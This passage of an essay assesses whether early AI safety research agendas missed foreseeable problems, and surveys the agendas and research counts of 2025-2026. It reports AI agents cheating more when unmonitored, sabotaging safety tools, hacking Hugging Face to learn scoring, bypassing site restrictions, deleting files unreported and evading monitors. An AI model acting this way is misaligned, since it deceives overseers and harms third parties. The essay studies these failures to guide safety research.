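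For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed a wider group. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. *Concrete Problems* came out during that period, so the replies are a real foresight condition for it.

The researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, about as many involving language as games. For some of these tasks, the table gives their median estimate of the number of years until AI had a 50% chance of success. The last column shows how Levermore (2023) graded the same tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey.

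| Task | Median forecast, in years from 2016 | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 5.6 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 6 | No |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 7.2 | Yes |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 8 | No |
| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 | Yes |
| Beat professional testers at every Atari game | 8.8 | No |
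| Write a good high school history essay | 9.6 | No |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 9.8 | Yes |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 10 | Yes |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 33 | No |

Levermore found that ten of the 32 tasks had been achieved, close to the roughly nine that the forecasts implied. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also judged the experts' overall sense of pace "just right", and counted the high school essay as done. These verdicts are now out of date. The median forecast for routinely proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 43 years, but AI was proving theorems of that standard by 2026.

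The errors had a pattern even in 2023. Levermore used only one of the survey's two ways of asking about dates, so the medians differ slightly from those in the table. By those medians, eight tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible by Levermore's cutoff date. Four had been achieved, and the other four were StarCraft, the game Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Six tasks had been achieved before the experts' median date, and four of those were writing Python, answering two kinds of difficult question, and explaining a computer's moves in a game.

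Part of this pattern may come from what companies chose to work on. The survey asked when a task would be feasible for a well-funded laboratory that wanted to do it, while Levermore counted public achievements. Once language models began to make money, fewer people had a reason to build a system that excels at Angry Birds.

Nobody asked the researchers which method would succeed, so the survey cannot show how many expected reinforcement learning to dominate. It does show that many of them expected machines to write essays and answer questions within about ten years. They could still have been surprised that one kind of system, trained mainly to predict text, learned to do all of it.

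### Early work on predicting text

By then, other researchers were training networks on large amounts of text. In June 2015, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google described a network that could hold short conversations after training on film subtitles and IT help desk chats. That November, Andrew Dai and Le trained a network to predict the next word in ordinary text, then trained the same network to classify documents, and the first stage improved the results of the second. Chatbot developers now follow the same order, pretraining and then fine-tuning.

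In February 2016, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues, also at Google, reported a large improvement on a standard test of word prediction. Their best single network lowered perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, from 51.3 to 30.0. A perplexity of 30 is about the same uncertainty as a choice among 30 equally likely words.

Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, which had done much of this work, so they could easily have known about it. But they had little reason to expect much from it. The help desk program often gave inconsistent answers, and each fine-tuned network did only one job. Nobody had shown that a network could learn translation, arithmetic and programming just by predicting enough text. The first strong hints came in 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2.

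A few people did expect bigger networks and faster computers to provide most of the progress the field needed. In the late 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that computers powerful enough for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. Admirers now count this forecast as a success, and it was right about computing power. But nothing in it suggested that developers would use those computers to predict text before they had humanlike robots.

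### Defining the counterfactual

A vivid counterfactual can make hindsight bias worse, so it is better to change only a little and specify the changes. Suppose that from August 2016, when all four agendas had been published, larger networks predict text slightly better but do not acquire other abilities. Developers instead invest in agents that learn by trial and error, first in games and simulated worlds, and later in warehouses, vehicles, financial markets and computer networks.

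Everything before August 2016 stays as it was, including the warnings already published. Funding, computing power, laws and criminals' motives also match the real world.

The scenario also keeps the overall rate of progress the same, so by 2026 deep reinforcement learning agents are about as useful and widespread as language models really are. This is the least realistic assumption, because reinforcement learning might have stalled without pretraining. But if AI had advanced more slowly, nearly every danger would look smaller in 2026, and the comparison would reflect the slower progress instead of the different paradigm.

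We have to leave open whether developers would have trained a separate agent from scratch for each job (specialists) or trained one agent in thousands of simulated worlds and adapted it to many jobs (generalists). Several answers depend on which they would have chosen.

### The six omissions without language models

Deliberate misuse would still matter. A criminal could use an agent that had learned to break into computers, an example Amodei and colleagues gave in their footnote about a "smart hacker" system. Armies would want agents that fly drones. Fewer people might be able to do harm, since building a simulator and training an agent in it takes much more skill than typing a request to a chatbot. The likely offenders would then include more governments and organised gangs and fewer lone novices. The change of paradigm therefore doesn't excuse leaving misuse out.

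Groups of agents would matter at least as much. Robots from different companies would share roads and warehouses, and trading programs had already triggered one another's trades in the crash of May 2010. Improvised teamwork might be missing, though. Language models can coordinate without any prior contact by exchanging plans in English, but agents without a common language would have to learn to coordinate by practising together, which developers would be more likely to notice.

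Faked good behaviour is harder to judge. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to break a rule only when no monitor is watching, but some language models can also recognise a test from a description of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put a recent Anthropic model in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These results took only a couple of days to produce, and peralice calls them very tentative. An agent that could not read would have had to learn the signs of a test from experience, so the problem would still have arisen, but probably later.

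The agendas' omission of dangerous-capability measurement would hardly matter if the agents had been specialists. The makers of a Go program know that it plays Go and don't need to test whether it can help with a biological weapon. Such tests are needed now because pretraining gives a model abilities that nobody chose. Generalist agents could also have surprised their makers, for example if one trained to manage computer networks turned out to be good at attacking them, so with generalists the omission might matter almost as much as it does now.

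The problem of removable safety training depends more on how developers build language models. Someone who strips the refusals out of a downloaded model gets everything the model learned in its expensive pretraining for almost nothing. Someone with a copy of a cleaning robot's network could also retrain it without the penalty for breaking vases, but would only get a robot that cleans carelessly. The problem would become serious again if companies published the weights of generalist agents, which nothing in 2016 ruled out.

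Hostile instructions hidden in text only work on a system that reads text and obeys it. Most agents in this scenario would take in camera images and sensor readings, so an attacker would fool them with altered images. Robots that took spoken orders would still be vulnerable to hidden voice commands, as phones already were in 2016. An outsider could therefore still control a system through what it sees or hears, but not through instructions planted on a web page.

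| Omission | Would it matter without language models? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Yes | Little, though the likely offenders would differ |
| AI agents acting together | Yes | Little, though improvised teamwork would be rarer |
| Faked good behaviour | Probably, but later | How easily agents could recognise a test |
| Measurement of dangerous capabilities | Uncertain | Whether developers built generalists |
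| Removable safety training | Much less | Whether companies shared generalist agents |
| Hostile instructions hidden in text | As text, hardly | How many agents took spoken or written orders |

### The remark about systems that only make recommendations

Amodei and colleagues explained the trend towards autonomy by writing that systems that only give people a recommendation, "such as speech systems", typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrasted these with machines that control industrial processes, whose mistakes people may be unable to correct.

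The authors stated this belief, so a critic can ask whether they had good grounds for it and whether anything depended on it, rather than guess why they didn't mention something.

The belief was reasonable as a comparison, because a person can ignore bad advice but a boiler responds automatically to its controller. The words "typically" and "relatively" allow for exceptions.

It was weaker as a general guide, and some of the evidence against it was already available. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay, which only wrote messages. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 survey included the question of whether a confined AI could talk its guards into releasing it, which would make words alone dangerous. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined software that gave American courts a score for how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Black defendants who did not reoffend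 were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The score could do harm even though a judge made the final decision in each case.

The remark also takes no account of scale. If a recommendation harms one user in a million, it will probably never hurt anyone in a system with a thousand users, but it will hurt about a thousand people in a system with a billion. The example of speech recognition was also a poor one, because a phone that recognises speech may act on it, and researchers had described attacks through hidden voice commands the year before.

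The paper would have listed the same five problems without the sentence. The sentence did give readers a mild reason not to worry about systems that produce only words, which later included chatbots, and this makes the paper easier to criticise than if it had said nothing about them. But the error was an overgeneralisation in a passage about something else.

### Choosing a problem when the future is uncertain

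A problem that matters in only one kind of future can still deserve a place on a list, depending on how likely that future is and what the problem would replace.

Suppose that in 2016 some authors think there is an 80 percent chance that future AI will consist of agents trained by reinforcement learning, and a 20 percent chance that it will consist of models trained mainly on text. Their agenda has room for one more problem, and they have three candidates. The table shows how much harm they think research on each would prevent, in arbitrary units.

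| Problem | If reinforcement learning dominates | If text models dominate | Expected value at 80/20 | Expected value at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Removable safety training | 1 | 30 | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| Deliberate misuse | 12 | 20 | 13.6 | 15.2 |

At 80/20 odds, safe exploration has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4, and removable safety training has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30, or 6.8. The authors would therefore be right to prefer safe exploration, even though removable safety training would be the most valuable of the three if text models became dominant.

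To find where that changes, let *p* be the probability of the text future. Removable safety training becomes the better choice when 1 + 29*p* is greater than 10 − 8*p*, or when *p* is above 9/37, about 24 percent. Someone who put the chance at 20 percent and someone who put it at 30 percent would write different lists, and it would be hard to call either careless. Misuse beats safe exploration at every value of *p*, so uncertainty about paradigms can't justify leaving it out in this example. Defending the omission would require arguing that research on misuse would achieve less than the 12 and 20 units assumed here, perhaps because nobody knew how to start.

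Timing can matter more than probability. In 2016 researchers could already test methods for safe exploration, but hardly any system had safety training to remove. Suppose that waiting four years would lose half the benefit of research on exploration but only a tenth of the benefit of research on removable training. At 80/20, starting early is worth 4.2 units for exploration and 0.68 for removable training. An agenda writer would have needed to be about 71 percent sure of the text future before putting removable training first.

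These numbers are invented, and real authors would have argued about each of them. But they show that the arrival of the text future is not enough to prove that the authors chose badly.

### How the verdict changes with the date

In about 2022, a critic could easily have called *Concrete Problems* dated. Many of its examples involved mops, vases and factory floors, while the most impressive AI systems wrote text and had no bodies. Soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, one LessWrong commenter had already complained that much safety work seemed likely to help with a hypothetical kind of AI and not with the kind companies were building.

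Reinforcement learning returned in late 2024, when OpenAI released models that had learned to reason through hard problems, partly by earning rewards for correct answers. Other companies followed, and used similar training for agents that write software and operate computers. These systems have a large environment to act in and a score to raise, the conditions that had worried Amodei and colleagues.

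Cheating soon became a common finding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. In November 2025, Anthropic published work on an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. Anthropic's researchers linked this behavior to reward hacking, so a model that learns to cheat at programming may also learn more harmful behavior.

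In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on their own message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

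This resembles a robot covering up a mess, although the agents were being tested, not trained. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that earlier training explains such behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task but can finish it only by breaking a safety rule. A monitor catches 10 percent of violations and deducts 5 points for each. Breaking the rule earns an average of 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, while obeying it earns nothing, so training will make violations more common. A monitor that caught 20 percent would remove the advantage until further training taught the agent to avoid being caught. Baum's analysis explains how rewards could produce this kind of attack, but it does not establish that they produced this one.

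Side effects have returned as well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October 2026 and earlier in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

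The vase has a close modern equivalent in tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent assigned to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Across 25 scenarios, agents cheated in between 0.8 percent of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8 percent, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

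Those low figures are encouraging, but a different test can give a different impression. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity evaluations with some of its safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Models that recognise tests, as peralice's seemed to, may also behave better in them than in real use. Almost all the evidence comes from tests and from incidents that companies investigated, so we can infer little from it about how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

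The investigations also ran into the third of the 2016 problems, scalable oversight. METR had so many long records to read that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, though it said they were often unreliable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An early search missed one of them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed most relevant.

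In those four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet. This supports Raji and Dobbe's complaint that *Concrete Problems* paid too little attention to the organisations that run AI systems.

A critic might have called half the list in *Concrete Problems* obsolete in 2022 and far-sighted in 2026, even though the paper and what could have been known in 2016 had not changed. Both judgements rest partly on outcome bias. The favourable one is no safer than the other, because another change in how companies build AI could reverse it.

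The omissions have not become less important either. Today's agents learn first from text and then from rewards, so they have the problems of both paradigms. The attack on Hugging Face involved reward hacking, which was on the list, and agents acting together, which was not. The two-futures example left out such a mixture of paradigms, and authors who had given it even a small probability would have had more reason to include problems from each.

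### Whether anyone can know what another paradigm would have brought

Somebody could object that this exercise is guesswork, because nobody in 2010 predicted what language models would be like in 2026, so we can't say what ten more years of pure reinforcement learning would have produced.

The objection is right about the details, and it is the reason for leaving open whether the agents would be specialists or generalists. The answer on dangerous capabilities is completely different for the two. But some answers hardly depend on the details. Misuse, for example, needs only a useful tool and a person with bad intentions. To show that misuse would not have mattered, someone would have to describe a 2026 in which AI is powerful and widespread but useless to criminals, which is difficult.

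Whether the authors should have listed a problem is also a narrower question than how reinforcement learning would have developed. The answer depends on what they could reasonably have expected from the technology in 2016, even if it would later have surprised them, and they left a fair amount of evidence about that.

### Whether the authors should have prepared for several paradigms

A different objection is that the agendas should not have relied on one picture of AI. After a 2018 AI safety workshop, one participant argued this using the example of New York in the 1890s. The city had over a hundred thousand horses, and their dung was a serious threat to public health. Sensible planners would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses, and the city had to deal with exhaust fumes and drunk drivers instead. The participant called this a "paradigmatic gap" and wanted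 researchers to pick safety questions that would still be relevant if a basic assumption about AI proved wrong.

The advice is good but harder to follow than it sounds. The same essay named specifying rewards as a problem that might disappear along with reinforcement learning. Eight years later, badly specified rewards are among the main suspected causes when an agent cheats. A researcher who stopped working on the subject in 2018 to guard against a paradigm change would have abandoned one of the problems that came back.

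Soares and Fallenstein had avoided depending on any one way of building AI, and critics found their theory too far removed from real systems. Taylor and colleagues instead studied more powerful versions of the machine learning methods of the time.

Another LessWrong commenter, writing in about 2020, wondered what would have happened if a small group had taken that second approach in 2010. Its early work would mostly have led nowhere, because deep learning had not yet taken over, but concrete results might have attracted talented people and money, which the group could have moved to deep learning once it began to succeed. Or the group might have become a laughing stock by 2015 and discredited the whole subject. Somebody else pointed out that the group could at least have created shared datasets and tests, which often stay useful after the methods they were made for fall out of use.

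The case for spreading effort is stronger across the field than within each list. If a hundred people were working on reinforcement learning agents, and text models had a 20 percent chance of becoming dominant instead, a few of those people could sensibly have moved to text models, where fewer people were working. This argument doesn't require each short agenda to include a text problem among its five or eight, but it does count somewhat against the four agendas taken together, because their authors knew one another and could have divided the work.

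Authors could also have taken the much easier precaution of writing next to each problem the assumptions about future AI it depended on. Readers would then have seen which problems to reconsider when language models arrived, and might have asked what the list would look like under different assumptions. Jessica Taylor came close to this by stating three assumptions, which required no knowledge of the future.

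## What the agendas of 2025 and 2026 may be missing

Some authors now state their assumptions about future AI in more detail than Jessica Taylor did in 2016. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's research plans. It has a chapter on five assumptions behind them and explains what the group would have to rethink if the first one failed. Tom Everitt, a co-author, had compared the older agendas in 2018.

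*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for work on all six test omissions, from deliberate misuse to AI agents acting together, so any gaps in today's agendas are probably elsewhere. Nobody knows yet which of those gaps will matter, so hindsight can't distort the search for them, but nobody can check the answers either.

### What five agendas cover

Shah and colleagues assume that:

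- developers will keep building AI in broadly the present way for the foreseeable future;
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level;
- nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030;
- AI may speed up research, including research on AI itself;
- abilities will not jump suddenly unless computing power or research effort does.

They concentrate on two dangers, misuse and misalignment. They define misuse as a user making an AI do harm against its developer's wishes, and misalignment as the AI knowingly doing harm that the developer did not intend.

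*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of Singapore's first meeting on research priorities, in April 2025, and was updated at the meeting of May 2026. More than 100 people took part in each meeting. The UK government's list is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025 according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). For Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, members of one research team described problems they thought important and then sorted them into categories.

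| Agenda | Main assumptions | Stated exclusions | Mentioned only briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | The five above, and that dangerous abilities will first appear in models from central developers | Governance, honest mistakes by AI, harm that no single person or system causes, superintelligence | Long-term theory |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Rivals gain by sharing some safety research | Policy research | Society's ability to withstand AI failures |
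| AI Security Institute | Government should concentrate on severe, widespread harm and threats to national security | Details of sensitive work, including work on dangerous science | Sexual abuse images of children |
| Anthropic | AI will already have transformed the world before the worst dangers arrive | None by name | Groups of agents |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Rivals gain by sharing some safety research | Policy research, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars | Gradual loss of human influence |

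Anthropic's researchers described their list as "more of a tasting menu" than a complete one, a disclaimer much like Russell and colleagues' in 2015.

### How much research each problem gets

Agendas show what their authors want people to study. To find out what people do study, Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had language models read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. In the first round, a model put each paper into one class, such as safety, ethics or reliability. In the second, it removed papers for which safety was only a side issue. That left 2,182 safety papers, whose share of all papers grew from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. These are some of their main subjects:

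| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 |
| Safety among many agents | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Control (limiting the harm a hostile model could do) | 2 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 1 |

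The method makes some of these numbers too low. Each paper could have only one main subject, so a paper that looked inside a model for signs of deception may have counted as interpretability. Counting conference papers also misses a good deal of work. The AI Security Institute, for example, has built more than 80 automated tests of models' hacking abilities, and laboratories and governments often publish such work in their own reports. The sorting was also imperfect. A second model disagreed with the first on 131 labels, and a human reviewer sided with the original label in 73 percent of those cases. But even ten times as many papers on deception would make up only about 6 percent of the total.

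Experts seem to want more work on some of the subjects with the fewest conference papers. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas, and 53 responded. Each person rated only the areas they knew, from 1 to 5, for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score for promise. Of these subjects, tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ranked second overall, tests for deception and related abilities third, and tests for hacking fifth. Research on groups of agents also scored consistently well.

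The exact order means little because very few people rated each area. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, and three people gave it the highest possible mark for importance. If one of them had given it a 3, its score would have fallen from 21.25 to 18.4 and it would have ranked fifth or lower.

Counts that define the field differently give different results. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023, including many on ordinary reliability. The most common danger in these papers was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes machines that resist correction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Only 4 percent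 of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion and misinformation.

Silva and Oduro agree with Strauss and colleagues that safety researchers seldom study what happens once people are using AI. In Silva and Oduro's count, about 1 percent of safety papers involved studies of people, and 0.8 percent used evidence from deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues think limited access to data is part of the reason. Companies have records of how people use their models but may not want to publish bad news about their products, and outsiders usually can't get those records. Researchers can therefore know about a danger for years without being able to measure it.

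### Problems that people describe but seldom research

People could lose influence without any machine taking it from them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill those roles, that reason to serve people would disappear. A short passage in the risk assessment chapter of the 2026 Singapore document recommends understanding this idea better but proposes no particular study.

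Researchers could still study this, though. Suppose officials in a benefits office review an AI's decisions, and the share they overturn falls from 10 percent to 1 percent over three years. The AI may have improved, or the officials may have stopped thinking for themselves. Researchers could find out by slipping in 100 wrong decisions each year, with the office's consent. If the officials caught 80 in the first year and 30 in the third, they would have lost much of their influence even though their formal authority hadn't changed.

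A small group might also use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. Soares and Fallenstein had already warned in 2014 about a few people having total control of a superintelligent system.

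DeepMind's definitions don't cover a case in which the head of an AI company orders its model to help overthrow the government. This isn't misuse as Shah and colleagues define it, because nobody is acting against the developer's wishes, and it isn't misalignment, because the model is doing what its developer intends. It isn't a structural risk either, because they use that term for harm that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's design. They acknowledge that their categories don't cover everything. They also want to limit how many people can access a model's weights on their own, which would help against a rogue employee but much less against the person in charge.

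Success in alignment could make this danger worse, because a model that reliably does what its operators want is more useful to operators who want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think other approaches could avoid the tradeoff. Researchers could start on the problem by secretly training a model to favour one person and seeing whether independent auditors notice.

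Most of the agendas do ask for research on failures among many agents. Anthropic's researchers put the subject under "Miscellaneous", while the Singapore group made stability among agents one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Shah and colleagues leave most of it out because they class it as a structural risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that large groups of agents can already cause trouble. If Silva and Oduro's 19 papers are a fair guide, the main gap is in the research itself.

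People who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it. *Brainrot* (2026) reports a search of about 18,000 AI papers from 2025 that found only 10 on threats to thinking and mental health. None of the papers from the leading peer-reviewed AI venues it covered were about loss of skill. Psychologists may well be studying the question elsewhere. But most of these agendas depend at some point on human overseers, who need to be good at their jobs. Raji and Dobbe made a related complaint when they wrote about drivers who trusted automation too much.

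Safety measures can also do harm. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models safer, worked badly for speakers of African American English. Researchers published these studies as work on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities, partly because Silva and Oduro normally count social bias as ethics. But they also checked the wording of all 254 papers on race, however classified, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Unlike the abuse of AI in 2016, this subject has researchers, but it is unclear whether the people who build safety filters read their work.

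The 2014 agenda discussed sentient machines in a footnote, and recent work also gives the subject little attention. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as harm to humanity, so their plan would not cover even terrible suffering by AI systems. One conference paper in six years was mainly about the welfare of AI systems.

It is too early to call any of these foreseeable blind spots. All of them have been discussed in print, but an agenda may have excluded them as part of some larger subject, and not all of them will turn out to be serious. A coup by an AI developer is perhaps the strongest candidate. It needs no new kind of AI, the basic worry was in print eleven years before DeepMind's agenda, and the only exclusion that might cover it is the very general exclusion of governance.

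### Whether the stated exclusions hold up

Shah and colleagues usually give reasons for what they leave out, so a critic can test them now. They exclude honest mistakes by AI because ordinary engineering methods, such as testing and gradual release, already make catastrophic human error extremely rare. This reason is plausible if developers use those methods. They exclude structural risks because each needs its own solution, often a new law or institution, which a company can't provide alone.

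The second reason is good for one company but weaker if everyone relies on it. Both Singapore documents exclude policy research, and O'Brien and colleagues left governance and social questions out of their survey. The AI Security Institute covers some of these subjects in its work on how AI affects economies and societies. Policy researchers also publish outside computer science, so the subject is probably less neglected than the technical lists suggest. Authors could settle the matter by naming a group that works on each subject they exclude. Amodei and colleagues would have struggled to name one for abuse in 2016.

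The first Singapore document called technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient". The second went further, saying that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, one of the most urgent questions is why companies don't use these methods, which is largely a question of policy and management. The second document does ask for research on how organisations fail to apply safeguards, so it doesn't keep strictly to its own scope.

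Shah and colleagues also put off addressing some dangers until there is more evidence. These include superintelligence and goal drift, in which a system changes its aims as it learns while in use. They expect warning signs first, because they assume abilities grow smoothly as computing power and research effort increase. But smooth growth doesn't guarantee enough time to respond. Suppose a sign appears when models still need ten times more computing power to become dangerous. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, researchers would have about 20 months. If AI made progress five times faster, they would have about four months.

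The group accepts that progress could accelerate like this, and hopes AI will speed up safety research too. Putting off work on these dangers is reasonable if that hope is right. A more cautious plan would do the slow preparatory work now, such as designing tests for goal drift, and leave only the solutions for later.

Some of the AI Security Institute's work is too sensitive to publish, so a critic in 2036 who finds a problem missing from the institute's agenda won't know whether the staff overlooked it or were working on it in secret.

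### Features of today's AI that could change

DeepMind's first assumption is more likely to hold than it seems, because Shah and colleagues define the present paradigm very broadly. It includes any approach that uses more computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. Their examples include AlphaGo and today's language models. By this definition the paradigm did not change between 2016 and 2026, yet language models made hostile instructions and the removal of safety training much more important problems. An assumption can therefore hold while the agenda that relies on it develops serious gaps.

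They support the assumption with the record of the last fifteen years, the money and skills that companies have committed, and the lack of a mature rival. They looked for obstacles up to about 2030 and found none that seemed decisive. But they acknowledge that rising costs will make cheaper methods more attractive, which is a reason for doubt. If progress stalled, they say, their plan would become less relevant, but so would the dangers. If a new paradigm took over, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" the plan.

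Other researchers do expect a large change. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued since at least 2022 that human-level AI will need systems that learn how the physical world works, rather than ones that mainly predict text. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in 2025. They expected agents to keep learning from long streams of their own experience, and doubted that human language was the best medium for thought. Silver worked at DeepMind at the time, so experts within the company had quite different expectations.

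Asking about particular features of AI is more useful than asking about the whole paradigm, and much of today's safety work depends on three of these features.

The first is that people can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The Singapore contributors want developers to keep this reasoning honest and readable so that monitors can check it. If models began to reason in strings of numbers instead, this monitoring would stop working almost at once, and methods for reading a model's internal activity would become urgent. Researchers are better prepared for this than for most changes, since interpretability is already the largest subject in Silva and Oduro's count. Anthropic's researchers already doubt that written reasoning always reflects what a model is doing, and they also want to train simple detectors on models' internal activity, though they say these are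 not yet reliable enough for use in products.

The second feature is that a model's weights usually stay the same between official updates, so a test before release applies to the model that people will use. If every copy kept learning from its own users, a million copies could become a million slightly different systems, and a test of the original would become less informative about each of them every week. Attackers could also train a copy to behave badly through ordinary conversation. Developers would need tests that run all the time, limits on what a copy can learn, and a way to return it to an earlier state. Silver and Sutton expect continual learning. Shah and colleagues do not expect AI systems to edit their own weights in the foreseeable future, but they object less to updates by developers and even suggest further training after release to make models more reliable.

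The third assumption is that one developer usually controls each leading model and can add safeguards to it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if dangerous abilities came from combining several easily copied parts. A criminal could then rebuild the part that had the safeguards and leave them out. The assumption is already weakening, since open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones by the Singapore contributors' estimate. The contributors responded by making society's resilience a main subject in 2026, including measures that help no matter who built the model, such as faster repair of software flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

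Another way to deal with an uncertain future is to define dangers by their effects. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch and Krueger built their agenda around "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the world and that people could not stop. They write that the concept should remain useful "even as AI paradigms might shift". But such a definition gives a researcher less to start on than a particular weakness in a particular kind of model.

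### Records that would help a future critic

A critic in 2036 will want to know what the authors expected, what they considered, and how sure they were. The authors can easily record this now, and it will be hard to reconstruct later if they don't.

Each assumption should have a date and a sign that would show it had failed. For goal drift, the sign might be the first widely used model that keeps learning from its users. Medicine offers some evidence that written commitments matter. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, researchers did not have to register their main measure of success in advance. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things had also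 changed, so registration may not explain the whole difference, but it does make it harder to redefine success afterwards. One speaker seemed to redefine success for *Concrete Problems* when they recalled it as a political project.

Probabilities would make the record more precise. If an agenda gives each of five independent assumptions a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59 percent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so a single failure is weak evidence of poor judgement. If it makes twenty predictions at 80 percent, about four should fail, and a critic could check whether roughly that many did. Levermore could grade the 2016 survey of AI researchers only because the researchers had given numbers. Writing the numbers down also guards against misremembering them, as the students did with their forecasts of Nixon's trips.

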